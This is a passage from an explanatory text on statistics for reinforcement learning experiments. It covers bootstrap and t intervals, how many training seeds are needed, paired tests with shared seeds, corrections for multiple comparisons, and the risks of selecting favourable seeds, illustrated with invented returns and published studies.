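A confidence interval for the mean also doesn't tell a user what to expect from one training run. If policies' scores are normally distributed, a 95% prediction interval for the next policy is

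mean ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

For A, this interval runs from 392 to 795, more than twice the width of the interval for the mean. Training more policies would make its limits more reliable, but its width would never shrink to zero, because the next policy will still differ from the average.

Patterson and colleagues recommend describing this spread with tolerance intervals. A tolerance interval contains a stated share of all policies, such as 90%, with a stated confidence, such as 95%. It can be computed without assuming a shape for the distribution, but this requires a lot of data. For example, at least 46 policies are needed for 95% confidence that the range from the worst to the best covers 90% of all policies. With five policies, that confidence is 8%.

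The shape of the distribution matters because the mean may not represent a typical policy. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 policies with DQN on Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must climb a hill. The mean return was about −425. Most policies got around −450 and a smaller group got around −250, so a single trained policy would be unlikely to score near the mean.

### Bootstrap intervals

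The *t* interval needs a standard error, and some summaries have no simple formula for one. Examples are the worst-environment score and the interquartile mean. The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by simulation instead. For an algorithm with *n* policies, the procedure is:

1. Draw *n* policies at random from the *n* available, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
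2. Compute the summary from the drawn policies.
3. Repeat this many times, often 10,000.
4. Sort the results and take the values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% as the limits of a 95% interval.

A stratified bootstrap resamples policies separately for each task, so that every simulated data set has the same number of policies per task as the real one. This is appropriate because each task has its own policies. Treating the perturbed environments of a single task as separate strata is wrong, because each policy's scores on that task have to stay together. Redrawing A's short-pole, nominal and long-pole returns separately combines the strengths of one policy with the weaknesses of another and makes the average look more certain than it is. This is the same error that reduced A's standard error from 28 to 20.

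Even a correct bootstrap is unreliable with few policies because it only resamples the observed scores. Four scores allow just 35 different combinations, and every resampled mean lies between the lowest and highest score. For Algorithm A, the bootstrap interval runs from 547 to 640, about half the width of the *t* interval. With five policies and normally distributed scores, a nominal 95% bootstrap interval contains the true mean only about 85% of the time.

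Sun and colleagues checked their intervals by comparing five runs with ten, and the formula with the bootstrap. Both comparisons showed close agreement, and Sun and colleagues conclude that their main results are robust to these choices. However, the agreement between the formula and the bootstrap is weaker support than it seems, because both methods ignore the extra uncertainty from estimating the standard deviation with few runs and therefore produce intervals that are too narrow.

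The bootstrap also can't account for a type of failure that is absent from the sampled runs. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of DQN's training runs on PuddleWorld, a simple navigation task, ended with very poor performance. At that rate, a sample of ten runs will include no such failure about 60% of the time, and a sample of five about 77%. In their example, all ten runs went well, so the estimated mean was too high, and four of the intervals they tried, including those from the *t* distribution and the bootstrap, missed the true mean.

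The sample Bernstein interval, which is more cautious, did contain it but covered most of the possible range. With that interval, they needed as many as 1,000 runs to detect a difference between DQN and another algorithm, compared with 30 for the bootstrap. Dropping the extreme runs would also narrow the interval, but it would hide failures. On another task, for example, some of their DQN policies learned to jump off a cliff every time.

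A short episode limit can also hide runs in which the policy gets stuck. Patterson and colleagues compared limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps per episode on Mountain Car. Shorter limits capped the losses of stuck policies, which made the algorithm look both better and more consistent. A small standard error can therefore reflect a short episode limit instead of reliable training.

### How many policies are enough

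Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often small experiments find differences that don't exist. They first compared two sets of five training runs of the same algorithm, DDPG, on the half-cheetah, averaging each run's score over its last 100 evaluation episodes. One set looked clearly better, with a 95% bootstrap interval for the difference of 259 to 1,564 points of return.

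Colas and colleagues measured how often a comparison shows a difference between algorithms when none exists. They took 42 runs of a single algorithm, drew two groups at random, treated them as rival algorithms and repeated the procedure many times. With a 95% interval, a false difference should appear in 5% of trials. With five runs per group, one appeared in about 10% of trials using the bootstrap. The rate for a method based on the *t* distribution was closer to 5% but still above it. Colas and colleagues advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. The exact rates are less certain than the general pattern, because every trial reuses the same 42 runs of one algorithm on one task.

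Patterson and colleagues instead recommend the bootstrap by default, because it makes fewer assumptions, and the *t* interval when the distribution looks suitable. The two positions are fairly close, since the bootstrap in the PuddleWorld example became accurate at about 20 runs, the minimum that Colas and colleagues set. With only five policies, the *t* interval is the better choice, although five scores are too few to show whether the distribution is close enough to normal.

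Small samples also make it hard to plan a larger experiment. Researchers often train a few policies first and use their standard deviation to calculate how many they need. With five policies, the estimated standard deviation is 6% too low on average and can easily be 40% too low. In an example from Colas and colleagues, detecting a difference of 0.9 standard deviations with 80% probability takes 17 policies per algorithm. An estimate that is 40% too low would lead researchers to plan for 7. Colas and colleagues recommend training at least 20 policies in the first stage and more than the calculated number in the second.

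In *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) tested eight algorithms on fourteen small tasks, such as balancing a pole and crossing a grid. They ran each combination of algorithm and task about 334,000 times, which gave them nearly exact values for its true performance. They then drew 1,000 smaller data sets at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per combination, and checked how often bootstrap intervals computed from these data sets contained the true values.

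When all tasks had equal weight, the intervals became reliable only at about 100 runs for each algorithm and task, according to the paper's text, though a figure caption gives 50. Even with 100 runs, the average interval was 0.15 wide on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of runs when several performed similarly, but took fewer when their performance differed widely. Including more tasks generally reduced the uncertainty.

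A standard error from 20 policies can still be useful, even though it falls below the threshold of 100. Jordan, White and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at the same time, so they set each underlying interval at a level of about 99.96%. The limits therefore depended on the two or three most extreme of 10,000 bootstrap results at either end, where the bootstrap is least reliable. An ordinary 95% interval for one algorithm is much easier to get right. Their results are stronger evidence against ranking many similar algorithms from three or five seeds, as researchers commonly do with benchmarks.

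The Atari experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, described earlier, supports the same conclusion. For control policies under altered physics, the number of policies needed depends on how much they differ and how small a difference matters. If A's true standard deviation is 57, estimating its mean return to within 50 points takes 8 policies, and to within 20 points takes 34. But four policies give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, with a 95% interval from 32 to 211.

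### The cost of more policies

With 100 policies instead of five for each algorithm and task, Queeney and Benosman's experiment would take about 600 days of processor time instead of 30. Jordan, White and colleagues accept that this much computation is often impractical. They suggest that researchers soften their claims about rankings and do more experiments on how an algorithm works.

They give an example with two ways of exploring a small grid of four rooms. They measured how close each method came to the best possible behaviour in every part of the grid, not only which earned more. Starting episodes in rarely visited places improved the policy over a larger area, which comparing returns wouldn't reveal. For a large system that researchers can train only once, they propose pausing the training, briefly trying a different method, measuring the effect and returning to the saved state. This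 gives some information about that one training run, but not about how much training runs differ.

Researchers can also reduce the standard error without using more computation by training more policies and running fewer rollouts of each. Suppose that training a policy takes 1 million simulator steps, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the test family has ten environments. Five policies with 100 rollouts per environment use 10 million steps, and nine policies with ten rollouts per environment use slightly fewer. With the standard deviations from the first table in this section, the standard error is 23.1 for the first design and 17.5 for the second. Step counts leave out the computation needed to update the networks during training, so the real trade-off is somewhat less favourable to training more policies.

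Faster simulators do more to make training many policies practical. Sun and colleagues simulate 4,096 environments at once and process about 190,000 steps per second, so one policy takes less than ten minutes to train. At that speed, 100 policies would take under 17 hours, less time than Queeney and Benosman needed for five. This comparison overstates the newer method's advantage, because the microrobot moves in a plane according to a simple equation, while a walking robot has many joints and contacts with the ground. Parallel simulators exist for such robots too, and Chen and colleagues used one for the drawer task, but they trained only three policies per algorithm.

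## Comparing two algorithms with fixed seeds and paired tests

The separate intervals for the two invented algorithms leave B's average lead of 33 points in doubt. Because the algorithms share training seeds, a researcher could instead compare A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and so on, and test whether the average difference is zero. This paired test makes B's lead look much more certain, but whether that added certainty is justified depends on what two runs with the same seed have in common.

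### What a seed fixes

The effect of a seed depends on what the program uses its random numbers for.

| Random draw | Stage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial network weights | Training | The untrained policy leans left in one run and right in another |
| Exploration | Training | The policy tries an action other than its preferred one |
| Choice of stored data | Training | The algorithm picks 256 recorded steps for an update |
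| Training environment | Training | Starting positions, randomised physics, the moments when an adversary takes over |
| Starting states | Test | The angle of the pole at the first step |
| Disturbances | Test | Sensor noise, the direction of a push, the length of a delay |

Patterson and colleagues divide these draws between two seeds. The algorithm's seed controls initialisation and decisions, and the environment's seed controls simulated noise and starting states. In one experiment, they changed both seeds in each of 50 runs. Changing both together is enough to measure the total variation, but separate seeds are more useful for a comparison because they let researchers vary the training runs while holding the test draws fixed.

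### Common random numbers

Let *A* and *B* be the measured average scores of two algorithms. The variance of their difference is

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2Cov(*A*, *B*)

The covariance is positive if the two scores tend to be high together and low together. It is zero if they are independent, and the variances then add up. Using the same random draws for both algorithms, a technique known in simulation research as common random numbers, is meant to make the covariance positive.

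If the two scores have equal variances and a correlation of *r*, the standard error of the difference is √(1 − *r*) times what it would be with independent scores. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the standard error by 29%, as much as training twice as many policies would. A correlation of 0.9 reduces it by 68%. A negative correlation increases it.

### Shared evaluation seeds

Chen and colleagues run 20 paired episodes of each policy in each test condition, always with the same evaluation seed. This is useful in one of their hopper tests, for example, where the simulator randomly sets whether motor commands arrive on time or one control step late at the start of each episode.

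Suppose a late episode lowers either policy's return by 300 points. If each policy gets its own draws, one might have 13 late episodes out of 20 and the other 8. This chance variation alone gives the difference between their average returns a standard error of 47 points. With shared draws, both policies have the same number of late episodes, so this source of error disappears.

The error cancels completely only if the delay affects both policies equally. If the delay lowers one policy's score by 300 points and the other's by 100, using the same draws for both policies reduces the standard error from 35 to 22 points.

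The program also has to keep the random draws aligned between the two algorithms. Suppose one random sequence supplies both the sensor noise at every step and the starting position of every episode. A robot that falls after 100 steps uses fewer numbers than one that walks for 1,000, so their second episodes begin from different positions. Restarting the sequence with a known seed for each episode prevents this. It also helps to give each perturbation its own sequence, as Chen and colleagues do.

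Fixing the seed can't make every disturbance the same for both algorithms. An adversary that computes false sensor readings from the policy's own network will produce different readings for different policies, even with the same seed.

Shared evaluation seeds help most when comparing two finished policies. They help much less when comparing algorithms, where most of the uncertainty comes from training. In the earlier example with five policies, ten environments and ten rollouts in each, the standard error of one algorithm's average was 23.5. If two such averages are independent, their difference has a standard error of 33.2. Removing all the rollout noise would lower this only to 32.6.

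### Shared training seeds

If two algorithms start training with identical networks and the same random numbers, they take the same first actions and collect the same first data. Each algorithm then updates its network differently, and the two runs diverge further as changes in behaviour change the data used for later updates. The same random numbers then apply to different situations, so a random nudge that steadies one robot may knock the other over.

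The runs can also differ from the start. OTP, the method of Queeney and colleagues, has two small extra networks that alter recorded transitions. If the program draws their initial weights before the policy's, the policy will start with different weights from the standard algorithm's policy, even with the same seed. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, one algorithm trained against false sensor readings uses a network with a memory of 100 steps. Its structure differs from that of an ordinary PPO policy, so their weights can't match.

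The two algorithms' results may still be somewhat correlated. Algorithms that learn from stored data all use the same fixed data set, so their data can't diverge as they train. A particularly bad set of initial weights might also hurt the performance of two similar algorithms.

Published comparisons seldom report how strong this correlation is. The drone experiment described earlier, in which runs with the same seed produced identical networks, used only one algorithm, so it doesn't show how strongly the scores of two different algorithms correlate. Anyone with the score for each seed can calculate the correlation, but a few seeds give a very rough estimate. If five pairs of normally distributed scores have a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about −0.68 to 0.96. With 20 pairs, it runs from 0.07 to 0.77.

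Pairing also increases the *t* multiplier for a 95% interval, because with *n* policies per algorithm it estimates the variation from only *n* differences, while an unpaired comparison uses 2*n* scores. If both algorithms vary equally, pairing gives a narrower interval on average only when the shared seed creates at least the correlation in the last column.

| Policies per algorithm | Multiplier, unpaired | Multiplier, paired | Correlation needed |
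|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.45 | 3.18 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 2.78 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 2.10 | 2.26 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 0.06 |

If the shared seed creates no correlation, a paired test is still valid, provided that the researchers chose the pairs before seeing the scores, but it is less likely than an unpaired test to detect a real difference. Running both tests and reporting the stronger result is not valid, because having two results to choose from makes a false finding more likely.

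### The invented returns, paired and unpaired

A *t* test divides the measured difference by its standard error. The p-value is the probability of a ratio at least this far from zero if the algorithms were equally good on average. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

The first row below pairs A's and B's policies by training seed and uses each policy's average return over the three poles. The second row pairs A's policies 1, 2, 3 and 4 with B's policies 2, 1, 4 and 3.

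| B minus A | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched by seed | 23 | 50 | 17 | 43 | 33 |
| Matched 2, 1, 4, 3 | −57 | 130 | −37 | 97 | 33 |

The average difference is 33 either way, but its standard error is not.

| Comparison | Standard error | *t* | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 35 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Paired by seed | 7.9 | 4.20 | 0.025 |
| Paired 2, 1, 4, 3 | 47 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

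The paired test by seed has 3 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of differences, so *t* has to exceed 3.18 for significance. It does so by a wide margin, but only because the scores were constructed to give the seed-matched averages of A and B a correlation above 0.99, which two different learning algorithms are unlikely to reach in practice. In the second matching, the correlation is about −0.84, so the paired comparison is less precise than an unpaired one.

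There are 24 ways to match four policies with four others, and only two of them give a significant result here. If the seed numbers were arbitrary labels, a researcher could find a significant result by trying several matchings.

The result also assumes that the differences are roughly normally distributed, which can't be checked with four values. A sign-flip test doesn't need this assumption. If the algorithms were equally good and the differences symmetrical around zero, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. All four favour B, and the chance of four differences having the same sign is 2/16, or 0.125. Four pairs therefore can't reach significance in this test, however large the differences are. Five pairs can't either (2/32 = 0.063), so an experiment on one task with the usual five seeds would need at least one more seed.

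### The unit of pairing

The invented data also contain twelve differences between policies with the same seed and the same pole. A researcher might treat these as twelve pairs, or average over the policies and compare the algorithms in three environments.

| What counts as a pair | Pairs | Standard error | *t* | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two policies with the same seed | 4 | 7.9 | 4.20 | 0.025 |
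| Two policies with the same seed and pole | 12 | 28 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| The same, after removing each pole's average difference | 12 | 6.4 | 5.22 | Below 0.001 |
| Two algorithm averages with the same pole | 3 | 64 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

Every row uses the same 24 returns and has the same average difference. The results differ because each calculation treats a different kind of variation as error.

With twelve pairs, *t* falls to 1.20 because B's lead varies between poles. B trails by 70 points with the nominal pole and leads by 120 to 180 with the long one. As with the standard error of a single algorithm, this variation doesn't count as sampling error if the claim is only about these three poles. The test in the third row removes it, but wrongly assumes that the three differences from each pair of policies are independent.

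The last row suits a claim about all the poles in use, but three poles are far too small a sample to support one. The first row has the right unit for a claim about the algorithms on a fixed set of poles, because each training run contributes one score. Whether its small standard error is realistic still depends on the correlation between seeds.

In a study with several tasks, matching by task is useful even if matching by seed isn't, because comparing two policies trained for the same task keeps differences in task difficulty out of the result.

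### The significance tests for OTP

Queeney and colleagues compare OTP with six other algorithms on satisfaction rate, normalised reward and normalised cost. A star in their main table marks a difference from OTP with p below 0.05 in a paired *t* test. They don't state what they paired, or whether the algorithms shared training seeds.

The number of possible pairs varies enormously. The table shows this for the experiment's five tasks, five training seeds and ten rollouts, supposing for illustration that each task had ten test environments:

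| Possible pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Average for a task | 5 |
| Policy, matched by task and seed | 25 |
| Test environment, averaged over policies | 50 |
| Policy in one test environment | 250 |
| Single rollout | 2,500 |

Treating policy-environment pairs as independent could change which differences are marked as significant. OTP's satisfaction rate is 7 percentage points higher than RAMU's, and Queeney and colleagues describe this as a statistically significant improvement in safety. Suppose they compared 250 policy-environment pairs, and exactly one of the two algorithms stayed within the budget in 20% of them. If the pairs were independent, *t* would be about 2.5, which is significant. But each policy appears in ten of the pairs. If the differences for the same policy pair had a correlation of 0.5 across environments, the standard error would be more than twice as large and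 *t* would be about 1.1.

These numbers illustrate how much the unit matters but don't establish the correct result. The largest gap in safety, 87% for OTP against 51% for the standard algorithm, would probably hold under any sensible choice of pairs. The gaps of 5 to 7 points over the weaker form of adversarial training and RAMU are less certain. A sentence defining the pairs, or a table with one score per task and training seed, would let readers check these gaps.

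Every test in the table is against OTP, so a missing star is also easy to misread. OTP's reward differs significantly from the standard algorithm's (1.06 against 1.00), but not from that of domain randomisation with the wrong parameter (1.06 against 1.02). These results don't show that domain randomisation earns more than the standard algorithm, because no test compares those two directly.

### Many comparisons in one table

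The table has 18 comparisons, three for each of the six other algorithms. If OTP were no different from any of them, about one comparison (18 × 0.05 = 0.9) would still be expected to get a star. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false star would be

1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 60%

Queeney and colleagues mark 13 of the 18 comparisons as significant, far more than chance would normally produce. But the 13 results aren't independent, because they all use the same OTP policies. An unusually good set of OTP training runs would improve OTP's results against every other algorithm at once.

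They mention no correction for the number of tests. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 18 comparisons, a difference would need a p-value below 0.05/18, or about 0.003. This keeps the probability of any false finding at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The stricter threshold is hard to meet in small experiments; with four pairs, *t* would have to be about 9.

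Holm's method gives the same protection and can find more real differences. For *m* comparisons, it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on.
3. Stop at the first one that exceeds its threshold, and accept only those before it.

Unpaired tests of the invented returns give p-values of 0.0009 for A's lead with the nominal pole, 0.039 for B's lead with the long pole and 0.65 for the difference with the short pole. Under Holm's method, A's lead is significant because 0.0009 is below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. B's lead is not, because 0.039 is above the next threshold of 0.05/2, or 0.025, and testing stops there. Without the correction, a researcher would report both leads as significant.

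For a very large table of comparisons, requiring that there be no false findings at all may be too strict. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, which suits an exploratory search for environments to study further. Its standard form assumes that the tests are independent or have a particular kind of positive dependence.

All of these methods need exact p-values, or enough data to calculate them. A star for p below 0.05 doesn't show whether the value was 0.04 or 0.00004, so readers of the OTP paper can't apply a correction themselves.

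The number of comparisons should include those left out of the main table. Queeney and colleagues report five further tests in an appendix, four of them significant. Researchers may also have looked at several summaries, test ranges or subsets of tasks before deciding what to publish. They can avoid much of this problem by naming one main comparison in advance, such as the difference in average return from the baseline.

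Larger benchmarks produce more false positives. Chen and colleagues test their interactive algorithms in 110 altered settings. Comparing two equally good algorithms in each setting at the 5% level would, on average, produce five or six significant differences by chance. Naming the best algorithm for each kind of perturbation also makes chance differences look real, even without a formal test. If six equally good algorithms had scores with a standard error of 5 points each, the leader would appear about 6 points better than average.

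### Results tied to a few draws

Fixed seeds make an experiment repeatable, but they also limit what it covers. Chen and colleagues run five policies per algorithm for 20 episodes each, which gives 100 episodes per algorithm in each condition. If every policy is tested on the same 20 sets of random draws, those 100 episodes contain only 20 different combinations of starting state and disturbance.

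In the delay example, the remaining error of 22 points came from 20 random draws. Training more policies and testing them all on the same draws would not reduce it, and the standard error across policies would not include it.

A better arrangement gives each pair of policies its own evaluation seed. A1 and B1 share 20 sets of draws, A2 and B2 share another 20, and so on. Comparisons within a pair are still fair, and five pairs cover 100 sets of draws instead of 20. This reduces the error in the delay example to about 10 points without extra rollouts.

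This applies to random draws within a test condition. The conditions themselves, such as the three pole lengths, should still be the same for all policies.

Training seeds have the same limitation. Patterson and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that fails to converge with every seed tried. Each additional failure strengthens the evidence that the algorithm always fails, but an untested seed could still produce a data order that lets it converge. A claim about what an algorithm usually does needs fewer seeds than a claim about what it always or never does.

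### Choosing favourable seeds

Researchers should never tune the training seed as they would a learning rate or network size. Those settings can improve the algorithm, whereas the seed only determines which of the algorithm's possible policies training produces.

Selecting seeds by their results can have a large effect. Suppose someone trains ten policies with an algorithm whose scores vary as much as Algorithm B's, and reports only the best four. If scores are normally distributed, the reported average will be about 37 points too high, which is more than B's lead over A. Selecting whole sets of seeds is just as harmful. If two algorithms are equally good and their scores vary as A's and B's do, someone who tries five sets of four seeds and publishes the most favourable set will, on average, report a lead of about 41 points.

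Researchers can select favorable runs without meaning to. They may rerun a disappointing experiment because something seems wrong, but accept a good result immediately. They may also leave out runs that crashed, although an unstable algorithm may have caused the crashes. Fixing a list of seeds before training and reporting every run on it makes such selection harder.

Patterson and colleagues describe a way to check whether the chosen settings depend on particular seeds. They repeat the whole process, including the search for the best setting, with new seeds. The second search may select a different setting and give a different final score. Repeating this many times shows how much the result depends on luck in both the search and the final evaluation, but it takes far more computation than retraining one chosen setting.

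An engineer who is choosing a policy for use, rather than comparing algorithms, can reasonably train ten policies and install the best one. However, that policy's winning score is probably too high. The engineer should retest it with new evaluation seeds, and shouldn't present the result as typical of the algorithm.

### When the same seed gives a different result

Two runs with the same seed give identical results only if the rest of the computation is also identical. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of addition can matter. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors may add many numbers in an order that varies from run to run, and training can magnify the rounding differences until the two runs produce different policies. New versions of a simulator or learning library can also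 make the policies differ, as can variable message delays like those in Gazebo.

Researchers can check whether a seed fully controls training by running it twice and comparing the saved networks. If the networks differ, the researchers have even less reason to expect a correlation between two algorithms that share the seed. The results can still be valid with enough independent runs, which would be needed even if training were perfectly repeatable. But the researchers should save the trained networks, because they can't recreate a particular policy from its seed.

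Physical robots have no evaluation seed. Testers can still pair trials by starting both policies from the same positions and alternating between them, so that a warm motor or a worn gripper affects both about equally.

Repeating an experiment exactly, with the original seeds, shows that the code produces the published numbers, but it provides no new evidence about the algorithm because it recreates the same policies. To find out whether B is generally better than A, another group has to train with new seeds.

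### Intervals for the difference

A significance test gives only a yes-or-no answer, while a confidence interval for the difference between two algorithms also shows how large the advantage could be. Researchers calculate it like the interval for a mean, but with the standard error of the difference. Patterson and colleagues recommend reporting confidence intervals instead of standard errors.

The 95% interval for B's average lead is 8 to 59 points when runs are paired by seed and −52 to 119 points when they are not. The table uses unpaired intervals because the correlation in the invented data is artificial, and the unpaired intervals are closer to what a real experiment of this size would give.

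| Environment | B minus A | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Short pole | 20 | −84 to 124 |
| Nominal pole | −70 | −98 to −42 |
| Long pole | 150 | 11 to 289 |
| Average of the three | 33 | −52 to 119 |

The average is not significantly different from zero, but that does not mean the algorithms perform alike. B almost certainly earns less with the nominal pole and probably earns more with the long one. Having 95% confidence that all three pole intervals are correct at once requires wider intervals. The interval for the long pole then runs from −37 to 337, which includes zero, so confirming B's lead there requires more training runs.

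Intervals also show whether a non-significant result makes a large difference unlikely or leaves it possible. Chen and colleagues measured a 2.5-point lead over IQL for algorithms with generative models, with an interval from −0.3 to 4.9. That interval includes zero, but it makes an advantage of 10 points very unlikely. The interval for the invented algorithms, from −52 to 119, leaves both a serious loss and a large gain possible.

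A very small difference can also be significant. In Queeney and colleagues' appendix, OTP met the safety constraint during 98% of training and the standard algorithm during 97%, and the difference is starred as significant. An engineer would be unlikely to choose an algorithm for that one percentage point. If the engineer decides beforehand to switch only for a gain of at least 20 points of return, an interval from 25 to 60 supports switching and one from 2 to 10 doesn't, although both exclude zero.
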